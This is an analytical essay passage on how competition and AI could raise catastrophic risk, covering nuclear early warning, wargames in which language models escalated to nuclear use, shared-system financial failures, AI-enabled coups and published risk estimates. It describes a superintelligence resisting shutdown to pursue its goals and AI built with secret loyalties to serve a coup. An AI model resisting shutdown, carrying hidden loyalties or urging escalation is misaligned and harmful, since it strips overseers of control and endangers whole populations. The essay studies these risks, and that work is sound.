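Competition gives armies a reason to decide faster. Suppose a missile takes twelve minutes to arrive and officers need eight to check whether the warning is real. Their leader then has four minutes to decide. If a rival deploys missiles that arrive in seven minutes, the officers can't finish the check in time, and software that does it in seconds becomes attractive even to a general who distrusts it. The rival will have the same problem as soon as the general's country deploys similar missiles.

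On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched if he had told them the attack was real. The malfunction could have happened without an arms race, but the Cold War made it dangerous because both sides kept missiles ready to launch at a few minutes' notice.

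Suppose each of two nuclear powers has one convincing false alarm every fifty years, and officers like Petrov catch 99 in 100. The chance of an accidental war is then about 0.04% a year. If officers come to trust the software and catch only half the false alarms, the chance rises to 2% a year, and war becomes more likely than not within 35 years. Better software would cause fewer false alarms, but it would have to reduce them fifty-fold to bring the risk back down to 0.04%.

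Governments have partly recognized this danger. By most accounts, the Soviet Union considered a system that would retaliate without any human decision, but kept officers in charge of the one it built, called Perimeter. Governments have been more willing to automate in cyberspace, where attacks take seconds. Edward Snowden said in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was developing a program, MonsterMind, that would block cyberattacks automatically and might one day strike back. If two countries had programs that struck back, each could mistake the other's response for a new attack.

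Language models are a newer concern because they can advise commanders without controlling any weapons. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few arms races ended in nuclear attacks. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China conflict.

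In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention, then chose an action that could differ from it, without seeing the other's choice. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

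GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for eighteen turns and then ordered a broad nuclear campaign just before time ran out. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and one such replacement turned this campaign into all-out nuclear war. Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had already escalated most of the way to avoid losing.

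Models seem much less aggressive when they make only one decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, but nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and was also the most likely to choose not to escalate at all.

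Payne counted whole games, which gave the models many chances to escalate. That explains only part of the gap, because a 1.9% chance in each turn would lead to nuclear use in about a quarter of games of average length, far fewer than he found. Having an opponent to beat may explain some of the rest, though the models and options also differed. Neither study shows what a government would do with such advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A leader with only four minutes to decide might not have time to ask again and discover that the advice was unreliable.

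The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. India repeated the principle in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Israel and North Korea have made no such commitment.

These promises cover the decision to launch, but not necessarily the systems that inform it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear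 weapons also called for human control, and warned about AI in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). A president who relied on a machine's report of an attack and chose from a machine's list of options would technically keep the promise, but would lose much of the control it was meant to protect.

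Competition can remove the time and the people that used to stop accidents from becoming wars. It contributes less to a war that a leader has already decided to start. The world would probably recover from a war that stayed conventional. A full nuclear exchange would be far worse than the Second World War. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because smoke would block sunlight. Other scientists think the study overestimates the smoke. Even in the worst estimates, some people survive, especially in the southern hemisphere, but it is uncertain whether they could rebuild.

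### When shared systems fail together

Automated financial trading has already produced a small crisis at machine speed. On 6 May 2010, about a trillion dollars of American share value disappeared within minutes, and most of it soon returned. According to the official investigation, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

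Other firms' programs bought these contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which made the market look much busier than it was. The first program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so if the resales raised that volume from 10,000 contracts to 30,000, its sales would rise from 900 to 2,700. Prices fell until the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

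The crash had several causes. Competition had made traders invest in speed, and the selling program was set to sell regardless of price. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later admitted to manipulating the market, on that day and others, with orders he intended to cancel, though experts dispute how much this contributed. The safeguard worked because the exchange had installed it in advance and could impose it on every competitor at once.

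AI adds the danger that many firms will rely on the same system. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance each year of a software failure that stops its payments. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five banks have one in the same year is about one in 40 million. If all ten rent the same system, and it has a 1% chance of failing each year, payments stop at all ten about once a century. Each bank is as reliable as before, so its managers may see nothing wrong.

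Financial regulators are increasingly worried that AI could disrupt many institutions at once. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks, told institutions to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the most immediate concern for the financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The International Monetary Fund also warned that AI could expose many institutions at once where they share software (Financial Times, *IMF warns new AI models risk ‘systemic’ shock to finance*).

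Europe's systemic risk board raised its rating of this kind of cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June. But it expects the same models to strengthen defences eventually, according to the MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026). The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that advances in AI had increased cyber and operational risks, but that the British financial system had withstood the economic shock of a war in the Middle East. These institutions warn of a possible shock but do not claim that one is likely to bring down the world economy.

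Competition helps explain why banks adopt AI before they fully understand it. *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (TechCentral, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial respondents were piloting or expanding their use of AI agents. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), in its final guidance in October, told banks to supervise agents closely but also listed "reduced competitiveness" among the risks of not adopting AI. The FSB had earlier suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees", and it now warned banks that agents do not reason like people.

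Shared failures can also happen without competition. A state monopoly that ran all ten banks on one program would have the same weakness, and criminals and hostile governments would attack banks in any market. But competition among AI developers can help the attackers by speeding up the release of models that find software flaws. Defenders then have to fix those flaws quickly, and the Financial Stability Board (2026) pointed out that rushed repairs can cause new problems.

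An accident can do the same damage as an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. When Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, workers restored it within hours by operating the switches manually at the substations. A company that has replaced such workers may save money each year, but it will not have them in an emergency.

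A purely financial collapse would be recoverable because governments can guarantee deposits, central banks can lend, and exchanges can cancel trades. A deep depression would still ruin many lives. Electricity is harder to restore if an attack destroys equipment, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. A blackout lasting months across a continent could kill millions of people by interrupting water, food and medical supplies. The affected continent would probably still recover as long as other regions could send help, so an existential outcome would almost certainly require a war or pandemic at the same time.

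### The case that only AGI could end human control

The best reason to think that only AGI, or something beyond it, could permanently end human control is that failures of banks, power stations and even armies do not actively resist repair. Today's AI systems need people to supply electricity, replace parts and correct errors. A disaster they caused would probably damage them too, and the survivors could switch off whatever was left.

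In Kasirzadeh's summary of Bostrom's argument, a superintelligence could have almost any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*) but would probably seek resources and continued operation as means to that goal (*instrumental convergence*). Even one whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to resist shutdown. Each resource it gained would help it defeat the next attempt to stop it, whereas a financial crash or a war eventually ends because there is nothing left to destroy.

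This argument makes extinction through ordinary institutional failure look unlikely. It does not rule out every existential catastrophe, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic can do permanent damage without an intelligent enemy. A dictatorship enforced by people rather than machines can also be permanent. But in each case AI adds to a danger that already existed. This is a weaker claim than saying that competition over AI will itself end humanity.

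Someone who accepts this objection may still worry about competition before AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that habits of cutting corners could last until companies build AGI, when mistakes might be impossible to correct. In that case, competition before AGI would cause a catastrophe that happens after AGI arrives.

### A deliberate seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Leaders of past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do their work and obey only the head of state. An AI company's leaders could also build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

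Replacing soldiers with AI could remove the check that their reluctance places on a leader. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders reluctantly. Members of parliament got into the building, some by climbing fences, and voted against martial law less than three hours after he declared it. Robots and drones that followed the president's orders might have cleared the building before the vote.

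A deliberate plan to seize power is in one way more dangerous than institutional drift, because the people behind it can look for the weakest safeguard, hide what they are doing and try again if they fail. Competition involves no such plan, and the pressures it creates often conflict. A coup could also be an existential catastrophe if it led to a worldwide regime that could not be overthrown. AI might help such a regime suppress revolts and replace disloyal officials, although the regime would still have to conquer or deter other states.

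Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses human experts, so their argument is strongest after AGI. Less capable AI could still help someone stage a coup, especially in a country where the armed forces and police have already automated many jobs. Selection pressure might lead to such automation even if nobody intends a coup. An army could buy obedient drones only because its rivals have them, and a later president could use them against parliament.

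The two diagnoses support some of the same measures, such as keeping people in posts where they can refuse an order, but they can conflict over how many organisations should build advanced AI. In the race model described earlier, developers are often more careful when there are fewer of them. Putting all development in one government project would end the race within that country, but it would also give a few officials exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Having several developers, each inspected by outsiders, protects better against a coup but leaves more competitive pressure.

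### What the published probabilities measure

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave the best-known estimate, a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century. He gave about one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are his personal judgements, not frequencies calculated from past events. The AI figure is mainly about systems more capable than people, so it is not evidence for a catastrophe before AGI.

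In a 2023 survey led by Grace, researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, although not all answered every question. The estimate does not separate harm before AGI from harm after it, or harm caused by competition from harm with other causes.

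A 2022 forecasting tournament partly separated recoverable from existential harm. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, gave a median chance of about 2% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and 0.4% that it would cause human extinction. Experts on the risks gave 12% and 3%. Both groups thought a catastrophe with survivors was considerably more likely than extinction, though survivors might still be unable to rebuild. The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, so participants had not seen most of the recent progress.

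No calculation can turn these figures into a probability for the selection-pressure argument. Forecasters would have to estimate the harm that occurs before AGI and how much of it would have happened without competition. They would also need to agree on what counts as a death caused by AI. If a false alarm from AI software started a nuclear war, one forecaster might count it as a nuclear catastrophe and another as an AI catastrophe.
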